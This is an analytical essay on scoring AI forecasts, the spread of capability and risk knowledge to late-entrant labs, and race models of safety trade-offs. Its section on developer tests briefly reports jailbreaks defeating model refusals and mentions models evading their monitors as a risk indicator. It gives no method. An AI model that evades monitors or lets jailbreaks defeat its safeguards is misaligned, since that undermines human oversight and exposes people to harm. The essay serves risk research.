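To compare two forecasters, a researcher can take the difference between their Brier scores on each question. Suppose one is better by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the better forecaster's advantage at the 5% significance level, the researcher needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 / 0.02)² = 784

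Detecting a difference of 0.02 between two forecasters' average scores takes about 780 independent questions, assuming a 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detection, and a standard deviation of 0.2 in the score differences on individual questions. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes only about 31. A short record can therefore show that one forecaster is much worse than the others, but it can't rank several good forecasters whose scores are close.

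Questions about AI are rarely independent, since one unexpected advance can settle many of them at once. If the score differences on every pair of questions had a correlation of just 0.1, 780 questions would provide less information than ten independent ones, and asking more of the same kind would hardly help.

### Predictions about what AI can do

Lab leaders have made few predictions that can be scored, and most came without probabilities. For example, Dario Amodei said on 10 March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

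Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the prediction just over seven months later. It interpreted Amodei charitably, counting only code at Anthropic, and estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into the company's shared codebase. Some teams had reached 90%, and counting scripts that people run once and discard would have brought the company's total closer to 90%. Amodei had said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not all. The prediction looks worse for the industry as a whole. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot to grade it and got an F, although a chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence.

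In January 2026, the head of Anthropic's coding tool claimed that AI was writing "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a more careful figure of over 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. It explains that leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, and that its own method probably misses some of the AI's work. Fourteen months after Amodei's prediction, Anthropic's own measure didn't establish that AI was writing 90% of merged code. Amodei expected the change too soon, but anyone who expected little change would have been much further off.

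Redwood Research interprets Amodei's prediction as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. That would earn a Brier score of 0.42, but Amodei did not state the 65% himself. The post's author also estimates having beaten Amodei by slightly more than one bit, or just over twice as much probability on what happened. This comparison is also a guess, because the author had not published a probability either.

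Digital Watch Observatory's *The Day After AGI* reports Amodei's later prediction that AI might do most or all software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months. "Most" and "all" are far apart, so people may again disagree about whether he was right.

Elon Musk predicted that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a graded list, judges this mostly false but notes that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to evaluate. If the prediction is counted as false, its Brier score would be 0.30 if "probably" meant 55% and 0.90 if it meant 95%. A less famous forecast on the list gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, in 2025. None did, so the forecast's score is 0.36. This forecast was wrong too, but its stated probability and clear outcome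 make it better evidence of the forecaster's judgment.

Targets are harder to score than forecasts. OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026. The company could affect the result by working harder or by choosing what to count as an intern, so whether it met the target is weak evidence of how well it predicts.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made many more checkable claims. The group graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that pace, a development expected after twelve months would take about eighteen and a half. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that the scenario's overall timeline was close to the lead author's median estimate when they started writing.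 The lead author therefore thought slower progress was about as likely as faster progress, so the slower pace is only mild evidence against his judgment.

The 65% also hides large differences between measures. A reply on Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the authors, points out that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. The lowest grade was for how much AI was speeding up AI research, mainly because, according to the reply, the authors had lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up had been to begin with. The AI Futures Project says it originally overestimated the speed-up because it had not seen METR's 2025 trial, described below, which came out after the scenario.

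### Predictions about danger

Developers' predictions about dangerous abilities are even harder to check. In the same March 2025 talk, Amodei said that Anthropic's latest model had not reached "ASL-3", the company's third safety level, but that its models might reach it that year. A model at that level could help an unskilled person do work on chemical, biological or radiological weapons that would otherwise take something like a PhD in virology.

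Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Amodei was right that the company would soon need to prepare for ASL-3, but nobody can say whether he was right about the danger. Anthropic had defined the threshold, run the tests and interpreted the results itself.

Once a warning has led to safeguards, it is hard to test whether the warning was correct. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been dangerous. A developer's assurance that a model is below a threshold is almost as hard to test, because even a dangerous model won't lead to an attack unless somebody tries to use it for one.

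METR's warning in spring 2026 about rogue AI agents can't be scored either, because METR didn't attach a probability to a specific event.

The table lists the main predictions and who judged the outcomes.

| Prediction | Outcome | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | About half of merged code at Anthropic after seven months | Redwood Research, an outside group |
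| The same | Over 80% of merged code after fourteen months | The developer |
| Amodei, March 2025: models may reach ASL-3 that year | ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution | The developer |
| Musk: AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false | The compilers of a public list |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025: a detailed path for AI progress | About 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures | The scenario's authors |

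### What the forecasting tournament found

The 2022 tournament described earlier, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, is a better test because its participants gave probabilities in advance and the organisers judged the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the participants' forecasts with the outcomes of 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025.

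Both groups underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard AI tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
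| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating these as yes-or-no forecasts gives average Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Both are far worse than the 0.25 either group would have earned by answering 50% every time. But these four results were among the tournament's biggest surprises. The errors are closer to one mistake than to four, because they probably have a common cause: language models improved faster than almost anyone expected.

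Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. The experts did better on AI, but the superforecasters came closer on green technology, which both groups expected to improve faster than it did. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. On both subjects the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made them more accurate where progress was slow and less accurate where it was fast. A tournament with more questions about AI might therefore have favoured the experts.

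Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Judging risk forecasts by their record can therefore mislead, because a rule that always predicts no catastrophe will score well until one occurs.

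The tournament also tested whether the more accurate forecasters held different views about long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. This result therefore supports neither the superforecasters' lower estimates of AI risk nor the specialists' higher ones. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments.

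Skill and risk estimates could still be linked, because scores on 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and risk estimates would appear as only 0.2. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

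The tournament offers good evidence for combining forecasts, because the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants were. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, so combining forecasts helped far more than choosing the most accurate group would have. The scores also revealed weak forecasters, since educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

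### When developers misjudged their own work

Experience with AI doesn't guarantee good judgment about its effects. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which the programmers could use AI.

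The programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. After the trial, they estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were even further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% reduction and 54 machine learning experts predicting 38%. The researchers paid these experts according to their squared error but never let the payment fall below zero. They acknowledge that this made the scoring rule improper, because an expert could safely ignore the chance of a very large error.

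The programmers could tell long tasks from short ones, as their time estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But they were wrong about whether AI helped, even after many hours of using it. One likely reason is that they did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. A lab that adopts a safeguard has the same difficulty, because it doesn't see what would have happened without it.

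The trial was small, and it tested early-2025 tools on large, mature projects that the programmers already knew well. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from it. METR (2026) reported a follow-up in February, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

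METR considers these results unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. The original trial is therefore good evidence that programmers misjudged AI's effect in early 2025, but it doesn't establish that they still overestimate it.

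Later estimates differ widely. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that its staff knew about the earlier trial and made their estimates more realistic. They may have overcorrected, since METR's team later underestimated how much development was speeding up at Anthropic.

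In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated from the growth in merged code that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic, provided that the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree with him. If researchers can't agree on how much AI already speeds up work, they will struggle to judge past predictions about it.

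### Why skill may not carry over to catastrophe

To estimate the risk of catastrophe, a forecaster needs to know more than how fast AI will improve. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of very powerful AI by 2030 at 90% and the chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe at 1%. Another puts both chances at 30%. Their overall estimates of the risk are 0.9% and 9%. If powerful AI arrives by 2030, the first forecaster's squared error on that question is 0.01 and the second's is 0.49. The first was the better judge of capability, but the result doesn't test their thirtyfold disagreement about how dangerous such AI would be.

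Even predictions about capability can involve separate questions. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. But someone who expects human-level AI to arrive late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it could still predict benchmark scores accurately.

Years without a catastrophe also provide very little evidence about whose forecast is better. Suppose one person puts the annual risk at 0.1% and another at 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would increase the odds in favour of the lower estimate by only 9%, and it would take about 250 such years to increase them tenfold. A catastrophe would strongly favour the higher estimate, but too late to inform decisions about preventing it.

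Some skills probably carry over. Somebody who ignores evidence or gives inconsistent probabilities on ordinary questions is unlikely to do much better on catastrophic ones. But the link would have to be strong for a group to rely on it to choose the best judge. Suppose, as before, that a quarter of the variation in near-term scores reflects lasting skill, and that this skill has a correlation of 0.3 with skill at judging catastrophe. If both are normally distributed, the forecaster with the better near-term score in a randomly chosen pair is also the better judge of catastrophe only 55% of the time. Even a perfect measure of near-term skill would raise this only to 60%.

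In the earlier example of five actors facing a harmful step with a true value of −1, the group had to be about 94% sure it had identified the best-informed actor before deferring became safer than voting. A near-term forecasting record falls far short of providing that certainty. It could justify leaving out the worst forecasters or giving some of the others slightly more weight, but not letting one actor decide.

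### What could improve the record

Redwood Research suggests that AI companies make more predictions about the next three to twelve months, with clear rules for deciding whether they came true. It also wants to praise companies that do this, because companies have a reason to predict nothing if people only punish mistakes. An outside body could judge the results, so that developers no longer decide whether their own predictions were right.

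Developers could publish *conditional forecasts* of risk, which apply only if a stated condition is met. Before releasing a model, for instance, a lab could state the chance of a serious break-in within a year if the model is released with certain safeguards and without them. Other labs could see how much the first lab thinks the safeguards matter, even if only one of the forecasts can be checked against what happens.

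Forecasts about whether a model is safe to release are hard to score. A lab will usually release only the models it expects to be safe, so forecasts about the ones it considers most dangerous will rarely be tested. METR's follow-up trial had a similar problem, because programmers held back the tasks for which they most wanted to use AI. Judges could still check a lab's forecasts about the models it released, but a good record on those wouldn't show that it was right to hold back the others.

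*Intermediate indicators* resolve more often. They include how often models evade their monitors, how many serious incidents occur and how quickly labs discover them. The closer an indicator is to the way a catastrophe would happen, the more a forecaster's record on it should reveal about their skill at judging catastrophe. In the numerical example, replacing ordinary near-term questions with indicators that had a correlation of 0.7 with that skill would raise the 55% to 61%, even if the scores were just as noisy. With a perfect measure of skill on those indicators, it would rise to 75%. Nobody knows the real correlations, and a developer can improve some indicators without reducing the danger. Redwood Research makes a similar point about the share of code that AI writes, which can rise because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

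Judges could also score forecasters' reasons. Two people who both put the risk at 5% may expect different things to happen along the way, and judges can check some of those expectations within months. Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones provide specific hypotheses. A scenario with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has only an 11% chance of being right about all of them, so judges should score each detail separately rather than reject the whole scenario for one mistake.

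Scoring reasons works best when the reasons include factual claims that outsiders can check. For broader arguments, the score would depend heavily on who the judge is. The specialists and superforecasters in the tournament spent months reading each other's reasons without changing their minds, so each group would probably have given its own arguments higher scores.

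## Does knowledge of the risks reach late entrants along with the capability?

Only part of this knowledge reaches late entrants. In mid-2026, the best downloadable AI models were roughly four to seven months behind those of the leading labs, but the developers of these downloadable models had never seen the failed training runs and incident logs from which the leading labs had learned. They could read what those labs had published about their failures, which might make a late entrant better informed than the leader was at the same stage. The evidence on particular developers is thin and mixed.

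### What spreads, and what comes with it

A model's *weights* are the numbers that store what it has learned. Some developers publish them, and anyone who downloads such an *open-weight* model gets the whole trained system without having seen the failures that led its developer to add safeguards. One of these safeguards is training the model to refuse harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse this training easily.

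Developers choose how much to say about the dangers of the methods they publish. A paper on a new training technique mostly describes the version that worked. Developers also publish plans for managing the risks of frontier AI, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such efforts are voluntary.

In *distillation*, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model may learn to refuse some of the same requests, but its developer won't see the test results that led to those refusals. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and training on its answers doesn't reproduce them. In June 2026, researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that the Chinese developer Z.ai might have distilled its GLM-5.2 model from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The claim, reported in Axios' *China's new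 open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), is unproven, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment.

People who move between labs remember failures that nobody wrote up, but usually only their own team's. Someone who left OpenAI in June 2026 might or might not have known about the agents' message board, since the company's own incident managers did not.

| What spreads | Capability | Knowledge of danger |
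|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The whole trained model | None directly, though the recipient can run tests |
| Published methods | Ways to train a similar model | Whatever the developer chose to report |
| Model outputs used for training | Some of the original model's ability | Some refusals, without the reasons for them |
| Hired staff | Skills, and a memory of what worked | A memory of what failed in their own work |
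| Unpublished know-how | Skill in building and running models | A sense of what tends to go wrong, which spreads only through people |

### Knowledge that stays with people

Nuclear weapons are an older example of a capability that spreads unevenly. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) distinguish explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols and so copy "by impersonal means". Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if weapons design stopped and no designer trained a successor, nuclear weapons would in a sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the process.

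Their main evidence comes from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie describes how the physicist Robert Serber could explain the idea of the bomb to the first recruits in five lectures in April 1943. Another physicist, Eugene Wigner, thought building a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The laboratory's first plans called for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries, but less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000.

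The staff discovered some of the difficulties only when they had real material to work with. In the spring of 1944, they found that plutonium made in reactors gave off far more stray neutrons than the tiny samples they had studied before. The bomb they had planned would probably have fizzled, so they abandoned the design that July.

Wigner knew the physics as well as anyone and still misjudged what he didn't know. A late entrant that has read every published safety report could make the same mistake, and so underestimate the noise in its own estimate. Such an actor is especially dangerous in the unilateralist's curse model.

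Nuclear weapons designers needed experience even when they had computers. In the late 1980s, designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that their programs accounted for at best 95% of the physical phenomena in an explosion, and sometimes only 50%. They considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield was within 25% of it. A newcomer with a copy of the program would not have had the experience to know when to distrust it.

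Knowledge of a bomb's dangers could sometimes spread more easily than the ability to build one, which was MacKenzie and Spinardi's subject. In 1942, Edward Teller speculated that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. His colleagues thought this implausible, and detailed calculations from well-established physics supported them. Any competent physicist with the same data could have checked the answer.

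AI capability may reach late entrants more easily than knowledge of its risks. A trained model is a file that anyone can copy, so it spreads more easily than the ability to build a bomb. But as Pachocki wrote, nobody has a satisfactory theory of when a model's values will carry over to new situations. Much of what labs know about this comes from watching particular training runs go wrong, and a newcomer can't work it out from first principles.

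### How long is the capability lag?

Most measures of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's.

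AISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares the model with American ones using other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a later estimate for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

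| Assessor | Date | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

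Epoch AI thinks its four-month figure probably understates the true gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Leading labs also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. But it adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap if the companies hosting open-weight models run them badly. Interconnects AI objects that both CAISI and Epoch AI test models with simple standard software instead of the tools the models were trained to use.

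AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. An early test suggests that one open-weight model was still some way behind. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, American and British government evaluators tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on 41 hacking tasks in July. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most severe outcome. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average.

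These figures are only a rough guide to late entrants in general, because some late entrants keep their weights private and OpenAI has published weights too.

### Worse informed, or better?

A late entrant that copies a capability doesn't go through the failures that came with developing it, so it may know less about the danger than the first developer did. But by the time it enters, users, testers and critics have spent months finding faults in the first developer's model. Whether the entrant is better or worse informed depends on how much of this knowledge is public and how long the entrant has had to study it.

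Suppose the leader had evidence with a precision of 1 when it took a step, while the entrant's own tests have a precision of 0.4. If the step is harmful, with a true value of −2, the leader would have approved it 2.3% of the time. The entrant would approve it 10.3% of the time if it relied on its own tests alone. If public evidence adds 0.1 to the entrant's precision every month, the entrant will be as well informed after six months as the leader was. If it adds 0.2 a month, the entrant's chance of error will fall to 0.6% after six months.

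A shorter lag leaves the entrant less time to learn. If public evidence adds 0.1 a month, an entrant ten months behind would approve the harmful step 0.9% of the time, and one four months behind would approve it 3.7% of the time. AISI found that the lag narrowed between 2025 and 2026, which could make late entrants more dangerous even if they were as careful as before. The example assumes that published failures apply equally well to the entrant's own model and that someone at the entrant reads about them.

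A late entrant may know more than the leader once did but less than the leader does now, because the leader can read the same public reports and has months of additional private records. The entrant could avoid all of the leader's early mistakes and still have good reason to defer to the leader about what to do next.

If late entrants are generally worse informed, we would expect them to repeat mistakes that other developers have already described and to skip tests for dangers that others have publicised. If they are better informed, we would expect them to run those tests before release and to have safeguards at least as good as the leader's were at the same level of capability. Comparing an entrant's model with the leader's newest one would be unfair, since the leader may have lacked some of its current safeguards a few months earlier.

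The 2026 break-ins are weak evidence on this question, because at least three of the four labs had theirs before any lab had disclosed one. If a new developer now left the same kind of internet connection open during its tests, that would be much better evidence that the warning had not reached it.

### What tests of particular developers show

The fullest evidence concerns Z.ai. CAISI found that the company had reported no results for GLM-5.2 on tests of hacking, agent security or safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* adds that Z.ai published no safety framework for the model. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, about two months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted international warnings about AI hacking, so Z.ai should have known that the subject mattered.

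CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 gave mixed results. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved writing a working attack on software. It was probably harder for outsiders to hijack than other open-weight models, though easier than the closed American models.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. The American models in the safeguard tests included Opus 4.6, which was about as good at hacking as GLM-5.2. Comparing these two models is close to the fair comparison described above, and it suggests that Z.ai's biological safeguards were weaker than a leading lab's had been four months earlier, although the models may not have been equally capable in biology.

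According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it on hacking and on biology with both beneficial and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

A lack of safeguards is weak evidence that a developer doesn't know the risks. Z.ai must have known that some hacking requests were dangerous, because GLM-5.2 refused them. A developer that plans to publish its weights also has less reason to train thorough refusals, since users can remove those refusals. It could understand the danger as well as Anthropic does and still decide that the benefits of openness are worth the risk.

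Z.ai was more cautious with its next model. In August, it announced that it would delay publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that only selected security partners had access in the meantime. Z.ai also acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public.

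The change is consistent with Z.ai having learned from public evidence, which by then included CAISI's assessment and the first accounts of the attack on Hugging Face. But the Trump administration also appeared to be considering rules for open-source models, and Z.ai may have wanted to look responsible. Z.ai may also have been reacting to its own test results, since it had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. Two weeks of preparation evidently did not remove the danger, since Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

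There is less evidence on other developers. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere, compares models from leading labs with others from Alibaba, ByteDance and xAI. GPT-5.2 had the highest average score on standard safety tests, 91.59%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 88.06%. All the models did much worse when the researchers tried to defeat their safeguards.

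Established labs can have the same weaknesses as newcomers. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many subjects, in both xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company with a closed model can at least fix such weaknesses after release.

### How warnings travel between labs

Public incident reports reach more developers than any other source. Anthropic found its own break-ins within two days of reading about OpenAI's, and a lab in Beijing could have read the same announcement. Z.ai almost certainly saw it, because Hugging Face used Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack after safeguards stopped American models from helping.

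Companies can share more detail about risks through private channels, but with fewer people. One such channel, the Frontier Model Forum, began in 2023 with four members: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members may tell each other things they would never publish, and a late entrant outside the group has to wait for whatever becomes public.

Evaluators that work with several labs can pass on general lessons without revealing which lab's failure they came from. But in late 2026 the embedded teams were all at Anthropic or OpenAI, so a late entrant would learn from those teams mainly by reading what they published.

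Government evaluators can fill part of this gap because they can test an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own servers and published the results, which Z.ai and every other developer could read. But it could do this only after the release, when nobody could recall the weights. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models for hacking risk covered certain closed models but not yet open-source ones.

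Labs keep some information out of all these channels because they are competing, and they withhold more for fear of misuse. The Firefox fixes were meant to protect users, but GLM-5.3 could work backwards from them to an attack. A lab that discovers a dangerous ability therefore has good reason to announce the ability but withhold the details. A late entrant then gets a warning it can't check, and may see the warning as an attempt to slow it down.

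Suppression can also backfire. MacKenzie describes how the US Department of Energy went to court in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The attempt failed, drew attention to the article, and officially confirmed some of the author's guesses.

### If labs keep their strongest systems to themselves

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading labs, universities and elsewhere. They asked what labs would do with models able to contribute meaningfully to AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government intervention. More broadly, 17 of the 25 expected companies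 or governments to reserve more of their advanced coding and research systems for themselves.

In 12 interviews, researchers mentioned that releasing such a model would help competitors. In ten, they said computing power used to serve customers is not available for research, and one suggested that $100,000 of computing might do as much research as $1 million in salaries. Those who expected public release mostly cited money. A startup founder said labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. Three interviewees doubted that labs could keep an advantage for long in any case, because staff change jobs, spies steal secrets and others make the same discoveries.

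Field and colleagues held the interviews in August and September 2025, before the AI agents of 2026. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. Their answers are better evidence of the pressures on labs than of how often labs will keep models internal.

The interviews also suggest that some developers may receive a warning and not believe it. Researchers at leading labs said they regularly discussed the risks of AI improving itself, and that their managers encouraged this. A professor from China said people there thought such self-improvement was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies were "very application oriented". Field and colleagues call their international findings speculative. If the professor is right, though, some late entrants have a problem of judgment as well as information, and publishing more incident reports might not change their minds.

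If labs keep their strongest systems internal, late entrants will have no outputs to distil, which should slow them down. They will also miss the user complaints, independent tests and public failures that follow a release. An entrant that reached the same level through its own research could at least learn from its own failures, but one that stole the weights would have nobody who knew how the model had misbehaved.

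## Does knowing more about rivals lead to safer decisions?

Knowing more about a rival's progress can make a developer more careful or more reckless, depending mainly on how close the rival turns out to be. Knowledge of the technology's dangers, by contrast, usually improves decisions. A developer needs both kinds of knowledge but may be well informed about only one.

### The danger and the rival

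*Technical knowledge*, meaning knowledge of how dangerous the technology is, improves a developer's estimate of a step's value. *Intelligence about rivals*, meaning knowledge of how far along the others are, changes what the developer expects to lose by waiting. Suppose the developer believes that if it waits, a rival will take the step first with probability q, and that this would cost it L. It then goes ahead if

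estimated value of the step > −q × L

Suppose a harmful step has a true value of −2 and L is 3. If the true chance that the rival goes first is 10%, the developer loses only 0.3 on average by waiting, so it should wait. The table shows how often it goes ahead anyway.

| Developer's belief about q | Estimate of the step has a sigma of 1 | Estimate has a sigma of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | 4.5% | 0.03% |
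| 50% | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| 80% | 65.5% | 78.8% |

In the last row, better technical knowledge makes the mistake more likely. A developer that is 80% sure its rival will go first expects to lose 2.4 by waiting, so it would go ahead even if it knew that the step was worth exactly −2.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when teams racing to build AI learn about one another's progress. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to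 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, µ is 2 and e is 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose the same level of safety and each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point, which raises its expected payoff by 0.005 × s. But the cut adds a percentage point to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Since s is at most 1, the gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams choose full safety.

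If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety of x/(1 + e), which here is half its capability. More capable teams therefore take fewer risks than less capable ones.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. The laggard could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. The leader therefore has to lower s to Δ/e, the point at which overtaking is no longer worthwhile.

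Public knowledge of capabilities can make disaster much more likely when the teams are close. If the teams' capabilities are 1.6 and 1.4, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. Once both capabilities are public, the leader's lead of 0.2 allows a safety of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the laggard's capability is 0.4 instead, the lead of 1.2 is large enough for full safety, and public knowledge reduces the chance of disaster from 20% to zero.

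The next table averages over all possible capabilities, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Race | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
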